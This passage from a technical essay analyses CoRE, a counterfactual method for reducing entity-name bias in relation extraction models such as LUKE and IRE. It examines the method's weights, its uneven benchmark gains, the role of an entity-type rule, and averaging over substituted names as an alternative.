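If a different sentence produced the same scores but did state where Gross comes from, CoRE would make the same change and turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The method penalises whichever relation the names suggest, even when the sentence also states it. Its value therefore depends on how often the names mislead the model, and by how much.

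Subtracting the entity-only prediction also assumes that names influence the model equally with and without context. If the model relies on names only when it has no context, which is possible, the subtraction would introduce a bias against the relation it predicts from the names alone, instead of removing a bias towards that relation.

### Which weights would be right

A simple model of the scores helps to explain the two weights. Suppose that each relation's score is a sum of three parts: evidence from the context (c), evidence from the names (n), and a starting score that reflects how common the relation is (p). Then

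full sentence = c + n + p

names only = n + p

no input = p

To remove only the names' contribution, one would subtract the entity-only prediction and add back the no-input prediction, which leaves c + p. In CoRE's notation, λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = −1. In the example above, these weights give 0.5 for origin, 1.5 for country of residence and 1.0 for no_relation. Country of residence is still the answer, but no_relation is now a close second rather than far behind.

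When both weights are positive, CoRE subtracts p twice. This lowers the scores of common labels, especially no_relation, so the model predicts relations more readily. That can raise macro-F1, and it helps on any test set with few no_relation examples, but it can lower precision on one with the usual share of them.

The range for λ₁ includes negative values, which would increase the influence of names. Names often help on ordinary validation data, so tuning on that data may not select the weight that removes their bias. The paper doesn't report the selected weights.

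### Results on different tests

CoRE's gains vary enormously from one test to another. The first three rows show LUKE on tests designed to make names less helpful.

| Test | Model | Measure | Before | After CoRE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED, filtered (2022) | LUKE | macro-F1 | 51.9 | 69.3 | +17.4 |
| TACRED after ENTRE (2023) | LUKE | micro-F1 | 45.0 | 61.7 | +16.7 |
| TACRED, DREB version (2025) | LUKE | F1 | 44.40 | 47.87 | +3.5 |
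| ENTRED, ready-made file (2023) | RoBERTa | micro-F1 | 62.3 | 61.2 | −1.1 |
| TACRED, standard (2022) | LUKE | macro-F1 | 58.8 | 61.7 | +2.9 |
| TACRED, standard (2022) | LUKE | micro-F1 | 72.7 | 74.6 | +1.9 |
| TACRED, standard (2025) | LUKE | F1 | 70.82 | 70.04 | −0.8 |

CoRE's largest gain is the least informative because it comes from the filtered set, which contains only examples where the entity-only prediction is wrong. CoRE subtracts that same prediction, so on this set, lowering the score of the top relation predicted from the names alone never penalises a correct answer.

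In the extreme case of only two labels, a program could score 100% on the filtered set without reading the sentences, simply by giving the opposite of the entity-only prediction, but it would be wrong on every example the filter removed.

The published scores show signs of this effect. LUKE alone scores lower on the filtered set than on the full one (51.9 against 58.8), but with CoRE it scores higher on the filtered set (69.3 against 61.7), which is supposed to be harder. The same reversal occurs for IRE, and for both models on Re-TACRED. The filtered set's small share of no_relation examples, which He and colleagues criticised, would also favour a correction that makes the model predict relations more readily.

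CoRE's lead over masking on this set is also uncertain. LUKE with masked names scores 54.5, almost 15 points below CoRE, but the same masked model has a micro-F1 of 72.3 on the standard TACRED test. In their study of entity replacement, Wang and colleagues (2023) report the same score for LUKE with both names and types visible, and 44.9 with the names hidden. The 2022 masking baseline may therefore not have hidden the names.

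The gain after ENTRE's search is better evidence, because the search doesn't select examples by their entity-only predictions. LUKE's score rises from 45.0 to 61.7 and IRE's from 49.3 to 64.2. The study probably repeated the search against the corrected models, though it doesn't say whether it did. Two other retrained versions of LUKE scored only 45.8 and 47.1, and names found against one model would normally lower another model's score less.

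CoRE's gains on DREB are much smaller, between 2.1 and 4.3 points across LUKE and IRE and all three versions of the dataset. All six scores on the original test sets fall, by 0.3 to 1.8 points, although He and colleagues say that CoRE does not sacrifice performance on the original data. For LUKE on TACRED, MixDebias reaches 62.44 on DREB, almost 15 points above CoRE. Part of that lead comes from training MixDebias on the same kind of swap that DREB uses.

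Wang, Mo and colleagues found that CoRE did not help RoBERTa on the ready-made ENTRED file. They give two reasons. CoRE is meant for settings where every relation counts equally, whereas their test keeps the natural mix of labels. They had also tuned CoRE's weights on validation data with the original names. Three of the five team members had worked on CoRE themselves, so their explanation deserves some trust. The first reason also agrees with the analysis above, since subtracting the starting scores makes sense only if the labels are roughly balanced.

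As further evidence, Wang and colleagues (2022) measure imbalance by comparing the model's predictions for each entity name with a uniform distribution over all relations. CoRE lowers IRE's imbalance on TACRED from 61.2% to 57.3%. But a uniform distribution is the wrong target, because a perfect model would score as highly imbalanced. For example, it would predict no_relation for most sentences about ShopperTrak, since most of them state no listed relation.

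### The part that entity types play

CoRE's rule about entity types could explain some of its gains. Under ENTRE, LUKE wrongly predicted in one case that the number 85 was an alternate name of an organization called Yoruba Academy. A rule that excludes relations that don't fit the entity types would prevent this error without any subtraction.

The 2022 paper tests most of CoRE's components separately on the standard TACRED test, but not this rule. These are the macro-F1 scores:

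| Version | LUKE | IRE |
|---|---|---|
| Full CoRE | 61.7 | 64.4 |
| Without subtracting the entity-only prediction | 59.5 | 63.4 |
| Without subtracting the no-input prediction | 60.8 | 63.9 |
| No CoRE | 58.8 | 63.1 |

If the type rule remained active in the second row, the rule and the no-input term together add only 0.7 points for LUKE and 0.3 for IRE, so the rule would matter little on the standard test. If Wang and colleagues switched it off in that row, its effect is unknown.

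Types may matter much more when the names are unfamiliar. In the 2023 study, LUKE scored 61.2 after ENTRE's search when its input included the entity types, with no correction. It scored 61.7 with CoRE, so the types alone might account for nearly all of LUKE's gain. IRE's input already includes the types, yet CoRE still adds 14.9 points. A strict rule can still help such a model because having the types in its input doesn't force it to use them.

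Differences in how researchers applied the type rule might also explain why the gains vary so much. Neither He and colleagues nor Wang, Mo and colleagues mention the rule when they describe CoRE, and the latter deliberately left type information out of RoBERTa's input. If both teams omitted the rule, their smaller gains would be closer to the effect of subtraction alone. Running LUKE and IRE on ENTRED with the type rule but no subtraction would settle this and require no new training.

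The rule comes from Lyu and Chen (2021), who made it the basis of a system called RECENT in *Relation Classification with Entity Type Restriction*. They retrained an older graph-based network on TACRED and reported 1,323 false positives, of which 144, or 11%, had a relation that didn't fit the entity types. The figure of 1,323 seems to be mislabelled. The network's precision of 68.4% and recall of 60.2% imply about 925 false positives, whereas 1,323 is the number of stated relations it failed to extract. If the rule changed all 144 predictions to no_relation, F1 would rise by about 1.5 points. Replacing them with the correct relation could raise it further.

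RECENT itself appeared to do much better than this. Lyu and Chen reported an F1 of 75.2 on TACRED, which would have been the best score at the time. But Olek (2023), in *About Evaluation of F1 Score for RECENT Relation Extraction System*, found errors in the evaluation, and the corrected score is 65.16. Types are useful, but RECENT's result is no reason to expect large gains from the rule on ordinary text.

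### Averaging over names instead of subtracting

CoRE estimates the influence of the entity names from an input without context, which the model may never have learned to handle. An alternative is to keep the context, run the model on several versions of the sentence with different names, and average the predictions.

Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, develop this idea for shortcuts in general. In one experiment, six language models learned to tell attorneys' biographies from paralegals'. The training data linked gender to occupation in 95% of cases, and the test data reversed the link. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so guessing gives 0.5.

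Models fine-tuned only on the labels scored 0.378, worse than guessing, because they followed the reversed shortcut. Averaging the predictions for a male and a female version of each biography raised the score to 0.945, the same as for models trained on balanced data. Without fine-tuning, the shortcut was weaker, and averaging raised the score only from 0.762 to 0.792.

Matton and colleagues also tested a correction based on an input without content, which resembles CoRE's no-input term. It left the score at 0.378. Such a correction shifts every example by the same amount, so it can't change their ranking. For the same reason, CoRE's no-input term can change how likely the model is to predict a label overall, but it can't undo the label's association with a particular name.

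For relation extraction, the method would replace both names with several other pairs of the same types. Suppose a model gives "founder" a probability of 0.8 for "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99", but 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 when the sentence contains three other pairs of people and companies. The average over the new pairs is 0.2, so the method would predict "visitor" instead. The choice of new names should not depend on the original ones, or the original names could still affect the prediction.

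This takes one run of the model per pair. The proof that averaging works assumes that each edit leaves all the relevant content unchanged. That assumption holds for a sentence that says where somebody was born, but it fails when the names themselves are part of the evidence, as with Ruben and Ruben van Assouw. Matton and colleagues tested averaging on occupations and on grading solutions to maths problems, so it is still unknown how well it would work on entity names.
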